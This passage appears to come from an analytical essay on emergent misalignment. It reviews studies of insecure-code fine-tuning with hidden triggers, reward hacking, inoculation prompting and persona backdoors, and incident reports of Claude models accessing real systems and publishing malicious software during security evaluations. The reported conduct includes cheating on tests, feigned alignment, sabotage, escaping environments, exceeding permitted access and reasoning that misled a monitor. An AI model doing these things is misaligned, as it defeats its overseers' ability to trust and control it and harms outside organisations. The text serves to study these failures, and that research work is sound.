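| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% good answers | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes (one question, about being bored on a trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

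GPT-4o trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned a class, so the hidden effect depends on the model as well as the cue. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the Python cue to 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without the cue.

These results change the high-level explanation, because the training can give the model a bad character that appears only in some contexts. Even a detail as trivial as the format of an answer can affect whether it appears. A tester who knew only that insecure code implies bad intentions would have had no reason to ask for answers in Python.

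### A sentence that limited the damage

The insecure-code experiments used artificial data, but something similar can happen in the training that companies use for their products. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks where the models could cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests ran. Scoring this way without doing the work is called reward hacking. Models that learned it also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research.

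The most reliable remedy they tried was to change the training prompt so that it described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still cheated on the tasks, but the bad behaviour largely stopped spreading beyond them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) had described the general technique a month earlier. A developer explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leaves the request out when people use the model. In the paper's experiments, which used ordinary fine-tuning, the prompts that most strongly produced the behaviour before training began worked best.

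Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect independently. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and included hints about how to cheat. One version of the prompt added that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested the models with an automated auditor and two staged scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained with the extra wording scored much like models that had never learned to cheat, while the other cheating models scored clearly worse. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models they tested.

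In an experiment by Jose and Stastny, a model trained to see reward hacking as harmless became more misaligned than other models when it later learned to cheat. This conflicts with the obvious explanation for why permission helps, which is again about character. According to that explanation, a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns that it is the kind of system that cheats, whereas one that has permission learns only how to pass a test. Convincing the model beforehand that reward hacking is harmless should then also help. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Judging by its answers, the model accepted the idea, defending reward hacking in debate and approving of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat without the special wording in the prompt, its misalignment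 scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

Artificial documents could change the outcome when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the model expressed those views after it learned to cheat. They conclude that the method has trouble overriding an existing link, such as the one between cheating and being bad. What training implies about a model's character therefore depends on associations that the model may not reveal when asked.

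*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a less favourable explanation of inoculation prompting: the unusual prompt ties the bad behaviour to a context that ordinary users never create. Dubiński and colleagues have evidence for this too. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 individually harmless questions with answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers when asked its name in the format used for those questions. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model rarely or never did so, but giving them the same instruction during testing brought the persona back almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also often brought it back. If the model had understood the original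 instruction only as permission, a prohibition should not have had this effect.

Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the exact training prompt was used again, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned if it had been trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent if it had been trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also removed the effect of similar and opposite prompts. Inoculation prompting is still worth using, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer who finds no bad behaviour in a standard test cannot assume that it has gone.

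Anthropic has since studied what happens when more of these flaws get through. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks and ways to cheat. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tampered with its own reward, broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. In a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, a model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of eight production models ever did.

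### Tests that were connected to the internet

The most recent episode involved a flaw in a test environment. After OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July 2026, Anthropic checked about 141,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth among test runs that the first check had missed, and a much wider search then found no others as serious. The models had been doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

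In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The models had said they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took their word for it. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and described two failures, the configuration error and the models' misaligned behaviour. The models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

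The clearest evidence came from an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps. In reruns, adding more signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to say it was real, but hardly changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the internet was real stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of reruns.

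Small changes in the set-up had large effects. A reminder of which systems were within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns after it. Claude Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real but proceeded on the assumption that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it continued (67 per cent compared with 69). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and in most of those runs the model did not try to change anything. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. As in the shutdown tests, wording mattered a great deal, but which wording mattered differed between models.

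Anthropic now advises its partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas a false claim can lead the model to misinterpret what it sees. The company also advises partners to check that each exercise has a solution, since models often look for one outside the exercise when it doesn't.

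Anthropic also identified a training decision that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that an obstacle was legitimate and giving up. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. It now thinks this was a mistake. In a later experiment, adding a wider range of such tasks reduced the average severity of biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

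Biased reasoning also made one of the safeguards less effective. A monitoring system that read Mythos 5's written reasoning flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the monitoring system to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and results, it flagged about half.

The four incidents were serious, but each involved only a single copy of a model working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The company believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented all four. Its pre-release tests had not revealed the risk, partly because none had combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

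### Mistakes in the set-up and surprises in learning

The reversed sign and the open connection were implementation errors. Someone who knew what the researchers intended could have found them by comparing the code or the network with that intention. The right response is ordinary engineering, including testing the reward on a few known examples, checking that an environment meant to be sealed actually is, and having a way to stop a run. Critics of idealised theory are right about errors like these, because proving theorems about agents would not have revealed them.

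In the insecure-code experiments, the researchers chose the data and the training procedure worked as specified. Somebody could have read every line of the code and every setting without expecting the model to praise Nazis, but a person who knew only that models learn a character from their training data might have expected trouble, and might even have guessed that a teaching context would reduce it. The detail had a large effect because of what it implied, and the reason can be stated in a sentence without mentioning code. The same is true of the prompt that described cheating as acceptable, although the experiments with cues show that superficial features of the text also matter.

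These results support the premise that small details can decide how a model behaves. They do not support the further claim that simplified descriptions must leave out whatever matters, because a simplified description can include what a piece of training data implies about its author. The descriptions in the earlier cases left this out because they were about agents with fixed goals or known rewards, not networks that have learned to imitate many kinds of people.

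The models reached real systems because a configuration error left the connection open, but that error doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept interpreting the evidence in a way that let it continue. If a company fixed only the network, the model might still do the same wherever it was given internet access intentionally.

### Whether earlier theory predicted these results

Defenders of abstract theory can claim some credit. The analysis of AIXI implied that a capable agent would exploit its reward channel whenever that yielded more reward than doing the task. Krakovna and Kramar warned that a trained agent might have learned any of several goals that fit its behaviour in training. Writing insecure code fits both "write this kind of code" and "harm the user", so their argument gives a reason to worry about which one a model will learn. The calculation about careful and malicious assistants is also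 an idealisation, similar to Solomonoff induction.

A sceptic would answer that nobody derived emergent misalignment from any of this before seeing it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) says that studies of the phenomenon have mostly presented their findings as chance discoveries, not as results of a search guided by unified principles. Krakovna and Kramar treated all the goals that fit the training data as equally likely, which gives no reason to expect that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise dictators. The calculation was done after emergent misalignment had been observed, and its learner is almost sure that the assistant is malicious after three examples. GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 and still gave acceptable answers most of the time. This does not refute the account, because a malicious assistant need not answer every question badly, but such a flexible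 explanation is hard to test.

Inoculation prompting is even harder for the older theories to explain. The added wording calls cheating acceptable but leaves the tasks and scoring unchanged, and the model learns to cheat with or without it. Yet the wording often makes a large difference to how the model behaves once the prompt is gone. This should not happen if reward alone determined what kind of agent comes out of training. The result supports the point Turner made when he changed his mind, that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal.

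The sceptic has the better case on the specific results. Earlier theory correctly predicted that models would exploit flawed rewards and that good behaviour in training could be consistent with more than one goal, but it did not suggest training on insecure code or changing the user's stated reason for wanting it. Betley and colleagues learned that the reason mattered by running the control experiment. A theory of how networks infer character could be just as abstract as earlier theory, and it would have to explain why Jose and Stastny's model readily defended reward hacking but still became worse when it learned to do it.
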